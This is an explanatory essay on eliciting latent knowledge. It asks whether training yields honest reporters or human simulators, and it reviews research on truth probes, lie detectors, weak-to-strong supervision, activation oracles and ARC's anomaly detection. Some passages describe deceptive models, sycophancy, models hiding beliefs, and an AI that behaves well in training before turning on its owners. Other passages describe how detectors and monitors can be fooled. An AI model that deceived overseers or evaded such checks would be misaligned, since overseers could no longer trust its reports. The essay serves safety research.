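Running time cannot distinguish two reporters inside the same fixed network, because a transformer sends every token (a word or part of a word) through all of its layers. This takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a transformer with a billion parameters performs about two billion operations per token, whether it is looking up a single fact or working out what a person would believe.

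The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a network can perform. Reasoning that takes 60 steps, each depending on the result of the one before, does not fit into 48 layers unless the network finds a shortcut. This limit could exclude a human simulator whose inference is long and sequential. But it creates no preference for 10 steps over 40, since both fit.

A penalty on the weights comes closer to a speed preference. Each layer normally has its own weights, so a network that performs the same operation in five successive layers has to store it five times, much as a circuit would. But the same weights serve every position in the input, so applying one rule to a thousand positions at once requires no more weights than applying it to one. If the predictor's state is spread across positions, a translator that checks every position with one rule could incur only a small penalty, while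 a simulator that needs several rounds of inference would be penalized for each round. A penalty on the total number of operations would have the opposite effect.

Research on grokking shows how easily such penalties can look like a preference for speed. In 2022, Power and colleagues found that small transformers learning modular arithmetic memorised the training examples, did badly on new ones for a long time, and then learned the general rule. Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argued that the general solution takes longer to learn but is more "efficient", meaning that it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Memorising needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the general rule does not, so above some critical amount of data a penalty on large weights favours the rule. As this account predicted, a network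 that had learned the rule went back to memorising when they continued training it on too few examples.

So efficiency in this sense doesn't measure how many steps an answer takes, and the preferred solution took longer to learn. Teney and colleagues later added that the difficulty of such tasks depends partly on the architecture. A breaker who cites grokking as evidence that training favours fast reporters would confuse the size of the weights with running time.

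When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, one strategy can take much longer than another, because each token allows another pass through the network. A 48-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens, for example, can carry out up to 48,000 layers of computation in sequence. A developer can create a speed penalty by penalizing the model for each token, but not by rewarding only correct answers. Even with a token penalty, a reporter can use fewer tokens by doing more of its reasoning inside the layers, where each pass takes the same amount of computation however much of the network the reporter uses.

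None of the studies above compares two solutions with equally long descriptions but different running times, so they give little support to a counterexample in which ordinary training picks the human simulator because it is faster. Counterexamples to an explicit speed penalty do not need to assume that ordinary training prefers faster solutions, because the builder has put that preference into the objective.

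### Are larger models harder to translate?

The case for a short human simulator depends on the premise that a capable predictor will use concepts far from ours, which would make the direct translator's dictionary very long. For years, interpretability research seemed to support a similar premise, because researchers who looked for a neuron for each concept mostly found neurons that responded to several unrelated things.

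In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this evidence was misleading. One neuron in an early image model responded to animals' faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed shapes, because it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With newer tools, Cammarata judges that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons have one main meaning.

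The estimate is higher for Qwen3-32B, a much larger and more recent model. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports Cammarata's preliminary audit, which counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". About 90% of the poles have one main job, roughly 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

Separate evidence for this comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. Researchers train these extra networks to break a model's activity into simpler parts, but they may not need them to trace how a model reaches an answer.

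The dictionary's size can be roughly estimated for GPT-2 XL, which has 614,400 poles, so 20 bits are enough to name one. If each of 10,000 concepts had its own pole, the dictionary would take 200,000 bits, far fewer than the 11 million in the invented example of a human simulator. If each concept depended on several poles, and each pole needed a 16-bit weight as well as a name, the dictionary would still take fewer than 11 million bits as long as concepts averaged no more than 30 poles.

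But Cammarata's figures measure how many meanings each neuron has, while the dictionary depends on how many neurons it takes to represent a meaning. Even if nearly every neuron had one clear meaning, "the diamond is in the room" could be spread across thousands of them. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made the related objection that someone might understand a neuron for pointed objects and still not know that it contributes to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. He also thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. Most of the uncertainty concerns that definition, since the sample of 500 is large enough to estimate the share to within about four percentage points.

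The rise from 70% to 90% is not good evidence of a trend either, because one figure is a percentage of neurons and the other is a percentage of poles. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly warns against reading the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement, though he considers the work an important advance. At most, the figures suggest that readability has not fallen sharply as language models have grown.

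Early optimism about readable features did not last. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recalls that in 2023 researchers found combinations of neurons in a very small model that seemed to stand for single concepts. By 2025, different teams had produced conflicting maps of the same larger model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" could respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection to God. Sparse autoencoders can even produce seemingly meaningful features from networks with random weights, so some features that look readable may reflect patterns in the input that the network never learned to use.

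There is also some evidence that different models represent the world in similar ways. Researchers covered by Quanta Magazine in January 2026 argue that vision and language models may be converging on a single representation of it as they become more powerful. If people's concepts are close to that representation, the dictionary might stop growing. But models could also converge on one that is alien to us. We can't determine which by comparing two models that both learned from human writing and photographs, since any resemblance to human concepts may come from the data.

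On balance, this evidence weakens the claim that today's language models need an enormous dictionary. It is much weaker evidence about which reporter training would choose, because readable neurons make the human simulator simpler too. A predictor with an easily found neuron for "the diamond is in the room" might also have one for "the guard thinks the diamond is in the room", in which case both dictionary entries would take 20 bits. The breaker can still assume a predictor with stranger concepts, but that predictor would be unlike the models that people have looked inside.

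### Narrow and general solutions

Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new data, gives more direct evidence of which solutions training favours. Turner, Soligo and colleagues study fine-tuning on data that contain one narrow kind of harmful behaviour in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. A model could fit such data either by behaving badly only in that kind of situation or by becoming worse in general. Fine-tuning can produce the general solution, and the model then behaves badly in situations the data never covered.

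This fits the reason for excluding the banana reporter. "Give harmful advice" is a simpler change than "give harmful advice only about this subject", much as the direct translator is simpler than a translator with an exception for 2022. The evidence also comes from real language models, so it is more relevant to a reporter than evidence from functions of seven bits. But the preference may come partly from what the model had already learned. If it already represents the idea of a harmful adviser, the general solution may need only a small change to its weights, and a network trained from scratch might not find that solution as easily.

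How general the solution is remains in dispute. Some of the strongest effects appeared when models trained on harmful advice about one subject gave harmful advice about others, which a sceptic can describe as spreading across topics within one kind of task. Finding a model that has learned the general solution is also not enough to show that training prefers it. An experimenter would have to produce a narrow model from the same starting point, check that it fits the data equally well, and see whether further training keeps it narrow.

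Researchers surveyed experts before publishing the original finding, and the experts found it very surprising. They knew how fine-tuning worked and could have written down both solutions, but they misjudged which one training would produce. A breaker who calls a reporter plausible relies on the same kind of judgement. The experts underestimated a bad general solution, so their mistake is not a reason to dismiss the human simulator. It doesn't show that training will produce one either, because the human simulator and the direct translator are both general rules, and a preference for general rules over exceptions does not favour either one.

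## Do networks trained on easy questions report the truth or the labeller's view?

An experimenter can test which general rule training favours by training a reporter on questions that its labeller gets right, then asking it yes-or-no questions that the labeller would get wrong. On those questions, a direct translator gives the true answer and a human simulator gives the labeller's wrong one. A reporter that answers 900 of 1,000 such questions correctly gives the labeller's answer to the other 100. A reporter that guesses would still match the labeller about 500 times, so only accuracy well below half would indicate simulation.

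The score is meaningful only if the labeller errs in a way the experimenter can predict and the model knows the right answers. The model's knowledge is hard to establish. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or produce the words as a reflex. They examined seven families of models that were supposed to hide a belief and found limited evidence that the models held it. Proving that a model believes what it denies is itself lie detection, so researchers can build such test models only if someone can detect the lie in at least one setting.

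### Searching for the truth without labels

An early experiment did without the labeller. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for the truth in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They gave the model a question such as "Are cats mammals?" once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the activations, then gave each version a probability of being true. They chose the weights that minimised

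[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

averaged over many questions. The left-hand term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the other penalises hedging. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across ten data sets and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and Ye's team also put questions with wrong answers before the real one, to make further mistakes more likely. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%.

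The method penalizes inconsistent answers, and Christiano and colleagues had suspected that a dishonest reporter could always pass a consistency test. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can bring this penalty to zero by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. The probe only has to assign probability 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent.

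They then added such features to a task where the model judged whether film reviews were positive. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, the probes did no better than chance on the reviews, and many sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word. When they inserted the opinion of an expert named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

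A probe that reports Alice's opinion looks a lot like a human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues warn that it may not track her beliefs, since it could just be checking whether the word in her opinion matches the word in the proposed answer. In a subtler version of the experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half the probes learned to report her answers on that topic, though they differed from the others only in their random starting weights. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that inductive biases determine which feature a probe finds, and that no good argument guarantees it will be the model's knowledge.

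### Models that make Bob's mistakes

The experiment comes closer to the builder's first proposal when it uses labels. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make systematic mistakes when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 32 + 41 = 83 and denies that it is 73.

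Mallen's team trained linear probes on prompts featuring Alice, with the correct answers as labels. Such a probe could learn to report either whether a statement is true or what the character in the prompt will say. Both rules fit the training data equally well, and their outputs differ only when Bob appears.

The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The best type of probe closed 89% of the gap between following Bob and following the truth. When they trained it on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it scored 0.79. Following Bob's answers would have scored 0.53 on that test and the ceiling was 0.87, so the probe still closed about three quarters of the gap.

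The result depended on which layer's activations the probe read. In the middle layers, probes mostly tracked the truth, but in later layers they sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. A linear probe cannot compute what Bob thinks, but near the output the model has already computed it, so the probe only has to read the answer. This is a small example of a reporter reusing the predictor's model of people. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on the training questions, which a builder could do without knowing about Bob.

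The experiments may have made honesty unusually easy, because the models learned Bob's mistakes in a brief round of fine-tuning on top of what they already knew. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which restricts how much the weights can change. When the researchers let all the weights change, the best probe closed 69% of the gap on Bob's hard questions instead of 76%.

### Strong students with weak teachers

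A probe leaves the model as it is. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned the whole model instead, and gave it a teacher that really was less capable. A small language model labelled a set of questions, mistakes included, and a much larger one learned from the labels. The measure of success was

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

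where each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is what the large model achieves when it learns from correct labels. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0.

On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. They recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and almost nothing on chess puzzles with the weakest supervisors.

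The students also copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. They often agreed with the supervisor more often than it was right, so some of that agreement must have been on wrong answers. For example, a student that agrees 80% of the time with a supervisor that is right 70% of the time must share at least a third of its errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. This fits the earlier argument that more labels of the same quality can favour the simulator. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also advises against training the strong model for too long.

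Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which seems to count against the breaker. But Burns and colleagues warn that their students had little practice predicting small models' errors, whereas future models will have a lot of practice predicting people. To see how much this matters, they made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to each prompt as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" They also tried adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when these contradict the labels. The table gives the average share of the gap that students recovered.

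| Training | Ordinary prompts | Supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Labels and the confidence term | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

This is about as close as the experiments come to the breaker's argument. It makes the labeller easier to simulate without changing the task, and honest generalisation almost disappears. The prompt is an extreme case, because the student only has to repeat a word. But a model that had already worked out what a person would say, as a good predictor of people might, would be in a similar position.

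Burns and colleagues also tried stronger weight decay, dropout and LoRA as regularisers, but none improved the students significantly. Weight decay is one of the complexity penalties that the ELK report suggests, so this result counts slightly against a builder's hope that an ordinary penalty will be enough. The evidence is weak because the researchers did not tune these methods carefully, and because there is little imitation to penalise in students that are bad at imitating.

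In a separate test with correct labels, models trained only on easy chess puzzles improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but did no better than before on the hardest ones. A failure like this need not involve a simulator, since easy puzzles may not teach a model how to solve hard ones.

### Telling the model who is judging

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to steer a model away from the human simulator by describing the judge in the prompt. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1. Accepting it earned s, a measure of how suggestible the judge was. The prompt stated the value of s, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. After training, the researchers told the model that s was 0.

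The model then accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the description. Of nine training runs that differed only in their random seed, six produced models that learned to adapt to the judge, and three produced models about as sycophantic as the original. The same data and objective therefore led to both results, which weakens any claim by a breaker or a builder to know which one training selects.

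The task is also easier than the SmartVault problem. Honest answers already scored higher than answers that agreed with the labeller whenever s was below 1, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had seen. In the SmartVault, no label rewards a reporter for contradicting what the camera shows.

### Truth probes and confident users

Researchers still disagreed in 2025 about whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that such probes generally failed to transfer between tasks. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue that a model can have both general and specialised representations of truth, and that a probe may pick up a mixture of the two. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds,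 worked well on the others.

Probes trained on ordinary truths did not work when the model deferred to a user. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions to find out what it would answer by itself. They then repeated each question with an introduction in which the user claimed expertise and stated a different answer. They paired cases where the model switched to the user's answer with cases where it kept its own, and the probes scored only about 0.55 at telling the two apart.

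The score does not show whether the probes were tracking the user's opinion or no longer tracking anything. If the user in a paired case endorsed the answer that the model kept, a probe for the user's opinion would rate both answers as true and score 0.5, the same as random guessing.

When Ying's team trained a probe on all the data sets together, including the one with deferential answers, it did well on all of them, so the information was in the activations. But a builder could not get this probe by training on easy questions, because it needs correct labels for cases where the person is wrong. Chat training also seems to have made the problem worse. Probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on deferential answers in the 70B model before chat training and 0.62 after.

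A model may still represent the truth when a probe fails to detect it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes work suggesting that a new context can rotate and rescale the direction in which a model represents truth, so a probe fitted in the old context misses it.

A perfect score can be misleading too, because the probe may have detected a feature unrelated to truth, as with "Banana" and "Shed". *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between lies about geography, science and history in a small model, but it used only 12 facts per subject, and the probe may have learned the template the lies shared. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), probes transferred almost perfectly between two sets of questions in four of five models, but they may have detected traces of the fine-tuning instead of dishonesty.

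### Detecting lies that training has instilled

Cooney's team built 13 test models whose beliefs they could check in the models' written reasoning. One model believes the user is female. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it says it doesn't know the user's gender. The researchers then tested detectors trained on much simpler lies, such as false statements about which country a famous city is in. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it labels honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

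| Detector | Lies the prompt asked for | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on its reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier of its replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another language model that read the written reasoning did better, scoring 0.82. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of this to having kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

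Fine-tuning does not explain the whole drop. The top and bottom detectors in the table still did little better than chance when the model was given its secret about the user's gender in a prompt, so this kind of lie was also hard to detect with them. The "Did you lie?" probe worked well on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop.

Across 31 models of up to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models when the prompt had asked for the lies. If capability always made a model's concepts harder to translate, the detectors should have worked worse on those models. But the lies concerned trivia, and a model can become far more capable without changing how it represents simple facts such as the capital of France.

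Fine-tuning for honesty has had mixed results. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that already censor certain topics. General honesty training made one model better at detecting its own false answers but did not help another. Asking a censored model whether its answer was false worked well even without this training.

In Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues' *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the most effective way to expose a model's secret was to write the opening words of its reply and let it continue. These models can easily put their secrets into human language. The ELK problem is harder because it includes knowledge that a model can't readily express.

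### Training a model to describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in ordinary language, and answers the question. It has almost the same form as the reporter in the ELK report. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models on a wide range of questions, in the hope that they would also answer questions unlike those in training.

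*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) discusses a shortcut called text inversion, in which the oracle uses the activations to reconstruct the text the model was reading, then answers from that text alone. The human simulator does much the same with the video and the actions. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks, descriptions of activations add nothing to what the input text already provides. A good score on such a task cannot show whether an oracle is using text inversion.

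Bauer's team tried to make the shortcut less useful. They had a language model split a written chain of reasoning in two and ask questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. This change raised the oracle's score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435.

They also found some evidence that oracles can extract more information from activations than the text provides. They asked the original oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. With access to the last 50 activations, the oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, better than the model itself did when given the full text and the same question. With only the final activation, the oracle scored 1.26.

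Bauer and colleagues still find that oracles often invent details. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which fine-tuned oracles fail to mention some concepts present in the activations.

Natural language autoencoders resemble the ELK contest idea of rewarding a reporter for being useful to a second AI. One network describes an activation h in English, and another tries to reconstruct h from the description. Training minimises the squared distance between h and the reconstruction (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The contest judges objected to rewarding usefulness because a reporter could convey useful information without telling the truth.

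Later results partly support the objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions identified the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of trials. But linear probes classified the same activations better than the describing network did. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, which a few distinctive words can supply whether or not they are accurate.

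A better test compares the descriptions with facts the experimenter knows. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with attributes such as the native language of an essay's writer, which a model may use to predict the next word but would not normally mention.

### What would bear on the worst case

In many of these experiments, something in the network tracks the truth even when the labels or the output do not, and training on easy cases often finds it. This is evidence that training today's models doesn't usually produce a human simulator. The failures don't reverse this conclusion, because most look more like guessing than like faithful reports of what a person believes, except in the weak-to-strong experiment where the prompt included the supervisor's answer.

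These experiments do not refute a worst-case claim about models with concepts that people lack, because their questions concern sums, capital cities, film reviews and the user's gender, concepts the models learned largely from human writing. In the invented example where the human simulator becomes the shorter reporter above 5.5 layers of abstraction, all of these experiments would be near the first layer. Burns and Izmailov's team varied how easy it was to copy the labeller, but none of these studies made translation steadily harder while keeping the labeller the same.

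An experiment in a simulated world such as the Game of Life could do that, because the experimenter knows the state of every cell. The labeller could be a short program that receives only the cell counts, so it would mislabel the churning walls described earlier. The experimenter would train a predictor on the full grid, then train a reporter on cases that the program labels correctly, and test the reporter on walls that the program mislabels. They would repeat this with larger and less compressible objects, many random seeds and several regularisers.

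The experimenter would need to check that the predictor still represents the damage to the walls, which they could do by testing whether it correctly predicts objects passing through them. They would also need to check that the simulator is learnable, which they could do by training another reporter on the program's answers to every case, including the wrong ones.

If the breaker is right, the reporters' accuracy on the deceptive walls should start near 100% and fall towards 0 as the objects become harder to describe. A fall to 50% would show only that the reporters had stopped translating well. If accuracy stayed high while the translator's dictionary grew a thousandfold, it would be much less believable that training switches to the simulator once translation becomes demanding, at least for networks of that type. The breaker could still say the switch happens at some larger size, but would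 need a reason to expect it there.

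## Can the assumptions be stated openly or avoided?

Until experiments show which reporter training produces, a breaker can at least write down what a counterexample assumes about training. *My research methodology* already has a step for this. When every algorithm looks doomed, Christiano may add an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible, then discard any failure story that violates it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that an AI working for people can gain influence as effectively as one working against them. A researcher could treat an assumption about training in the same way.

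### Naming a class of biases

The breaker names a class of learning procedures, and the builder's method has to produce a good reporter under every procedure in the class. Take the counterexample to penalising complexity, in which honest translation needs a longer program than simulating a person. The breaker could declare three things:

1. Among the reporters with the lowest loss, training returns one that is at most s bits longer than the shortest, in a stated programming language.
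2. The labels contain no mistakes, and the human simulator H reproduces all of them.
3. The predictor's concepts are so unlike ours that T, the shortest reporter that always answers honestly about the diamond, is more than s bits longer than H.

If training returns a reporter R, then

length(R) ≤ length(H) + s < length(T)

R is shorter than every reporter that is always honest about the diamond, so it gives a dishonest answer about the diamond in at least one case. R may not be the human simulator, because some odder reporter might be shorter than the simulator.

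In the earlier invented example, the simulator takes 11 million bits and the translator takes 2 million for each layer of abstraction. If training always found the shortest reporter, the breaker would need a predictor with six layers, which makes the translator 12 million bits long. If training can produce a reporter up to 3 million bits longer than the shortest, the translator has to exceed 14 million bits, so the predictor needs eight layers.

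The allowance s can also cover the choice of programming language. If changing languages never alters a program's length by more than C bits, a procedure that comes within s bits of the shortest program in one language comes within s + 2C bits of the shortest in any other. If s and C are both 1 million, the total is the 3 million bits above. One declaration therefore covers a family of biases, and this counterexample defeats the complexity penalty under all of them.

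An experimenter can estimate s on tasks whose shortest solution is already known. The parity rule described earlier takes about 10 bits. A network that memorises 1,000 yes-or-no labels instead of learning the rule uses roughly 990 bits more than the shortest solution. If this gap keeps growing with the size of the task, no fixed s will work, and the breaker has to restate the first declaration.

The builder gets this clarity by promising less. A method that works for every procedure in the class may fail for one outside it, and somebody still has to argue that the class includes the procedures developers will use. Christiano expects most alignment schemes to depend on some facts that only experiments can supply, such as whether a certain task is easy enough for models. He considers such facts unusually easy to check, because future models can probably do whatever today's can. Facts about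 what training tends to produce are less likely to hold for future models. A larger network could run either reporter as easily as a smaller network, yet training could still give it a different reporter.

### Training many reporters

A builder who does not know which bias favours honesty can try several. Christiano and colleagues recommend this for anyone facing a powerful AI at short notice. They would train many reporters with different regularisers, architectures, optimisers and sources of labels, and treat a plan as dangerous if even one reporter mentions tampering.

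Christiano and colleagues would listen to a single dissenting reporter because of how they expect reporters to fail. A reporter that does well in training and badly elsewhere is most likely doing something like simulating a person, and a person who sees a full pedestal thinks all is well. If one reporter gives an alarming answer that no person would have given, it has probably drawn on something the predictor knows. They warn that this reasoning fails as soon as someone trains a reporter to say alarming things, or to differ from the others for variety.

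The builder still has to assume that at least one of the reporters will report the tampering. That assumption is safer if the reporters fail independently. If each of ten reporters had an independent 30% chance of being honest, the chance that none were honest would be 0.7^10, or about 3%. But if there is a 70% chance that the predictor's concepts are alien enough to make all ten simulate people, ten reporters are no better than one. A breaker can assume this shared failure because the ELK contest's list of hard features allows a test case to combine a vast, alien predictor with easy human inference.

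More reporters also raise more false alarms. If each of ten reporters independently objects to 1% of safe plans, the owner has to reject 9.6% of those plans, and with a hundred reporters, 63%. The owner will be tempted to remove the reporters that object most often. But when people cannot detect tampering, a true alarm looks the same as a false one, and an owner who removes every reporter whose alarms nobody can confirm will be left with the human simulators. Christiano (2026) has a similar worry in *Returning to ARC* about AI assistants that watch for threats, since people may be unable to tell when an assistant is raising a false alarm.

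### Asking why the answers make sense

A builder could examine why a reporter's answers fit together instead of relying on training to prefer the right reporter. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11, and both reporters answer accordingly. The direct translator's answers fit together because the predictor represents the diamond at both times and connects those representations, perhaps through a large weight between two neurons. The human simulator's answers fit together because it searches for a story that a person would find coherent.

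Christiano and colleagues suggest searching for a reporter together with a reason, meaning a way to verify that its answers are consistent. The crudest reason is to run everything on many inputs and look. A builder could prefer simpler reasons, or ones that depend on facts about the predictor and not on the workings of the reporter. A more principled option is to let M be the hypothesis that the reporter correctly matches the parts of the two models that describe the same things, and to calculate

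P(this reason | M) / P(this reason | a random reporter)

If M had a prior probability of one in a billion, this ratio would have to exceed about a billion before M became more likely than not. The human simulator should fail the test, because its search for coherent stories already explains their coherence. This was probably the approach that excited Christiano and colleagues most in 2021, but they had no good answer to what a reason is.

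In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) returns to the diamond example and looks for a way to distinguish cases where the diamond stays in the vault from cases where it only appears to. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, describes the plan in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. Researchers collect many cases in which nobody tampered with the cameras, and find an explanation of why the cameras keep showing the diamond. The explanation depends on the diamond staying there. In later cases, a detector raises an alarm if the cameras show the diamond for some other reason.

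This plan has no reporter, so it does not matter which reporter training tends to produce. But it assumes that the original cases contain no tampering, including tampering that people could not have noticed. It also needs a kind of explanation that nobody yet knows how to produce. These explanations would not be readable, and ARC hopes to write them in a formal language for heuristic arguments. An example of a heuristic argument is the one that convinces mathematicians, without proving it, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2.

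### What counts as the usual reason?

Some facts have no explanation inside a model. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) gives the example of a language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama". It does this because "Obama" followed "Barack" in its training text, and an explanation of the model has to take that as given. But if researchers may take facts as given, they might also accept that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, and then a deceptive model would pass.

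The detector also has to distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to seize the diamond, and the SmartVault's AI defeats them with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never came up in the original cases, so the detector may raise a false alarm. It may also miss a real betrayal, because an AI that behaved well in training only to serve its long-term plans is arguably still acting for its usual reason when it turns on its owners.

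ARC considered a repair that relies on half-finished tampering usually being detectable. If the AI fakes the picture from only one of two cameras, the pictures won't match. If an honest AI stops halfway through defending the diamond, the diamond may be stolen, but both cameras will show that it is gone. Matolcsi points out that this isn't true when the robber is also attacking the cameras. An honest AI that stops halfway then protects only one camera and the robber can tamper with the other, so the pictures don't match even though the AI did nothing wrong.

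Researchers can already test simpler detectors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used features from inside the model to train detectors to flag test cases that differ substantially from the training cases. Such a detector needs a measure of difference, and whether the battle of the robots or the hacked camera looks stranger will depend on that measure, much as the choice between two reporters depends on the bias.

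### The programme in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed its priorities. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent overview by one of its researchers, says that anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture. ARC now plans to record structure as it forms in a network during training and use that record to estimate how often the finished model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate.

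The estimate has to be what ARC calls mechanistic, meaning it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. The overview illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2^30. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40, ordinary sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and gives 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from the heuristic assumption that the two kinds are equally common and that one number's score carries no information about another's. It therefore counts the unchecked numbers as zero on average and divides 40 by 2^30, which gives about 0.00000004. By the same rule, a thousand honest answers from a model would be no evidence about the next one. A developer who follows the rule never has to assume that training produced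 a model that generalises well.

ARC has an estimator that beats sampling on average for one simple type of network with random weights. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find that structure and use it in an estimate. It wants to watch training because the finished weights might be as hard to read as an obfuscated program. This approach still assumes that an observer can recognise the structure as it forms during training.

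Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, says the plan depends on two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a computation does has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

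### Does preferring short explanations bring simplicity back?

In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, answered Matolcsi's objection about facts that have no explanation. ARC now intends to explain everything about the model's own computation and to take only facts about the outside world as given, preferring simpler ones. One simple fact about text is that "Obama" follows "Barack". But the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so no reasonable learner would adopt it as a basic fact about the data.

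This is a simplicity prior, but the builder now has more control over it. When a breaker says that training would find the human simulator, the claim depends on which solutions gradient descent tends to find, and people have to discover that by experiment. ARC would write the preference among explanations into its own objective. It would still have to assume that its search finds explanations that score well, and it hopes to use gradient descent for that search too.

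The breaker can also compare the lengths of explanations, as with reporters. Suppose the simulator's answers are coherent because the camera's pictures are, and the pictures are coherent because the diamond really stays in place. The explanation for the simulator then contains the explanation for the translator and adds a model of a person, so it is longer for any predictor, just as the banana reporter is always longer than the translator. The builder would then be in a much better position than when comparing a dictionary with a model of a person. But a predictor might forecast coherent pictures using concepts unrelated to diamonds. An explanation of the pictures could then leave out the dictionary, and the simulator's explanation might again be shorter than the translator's.

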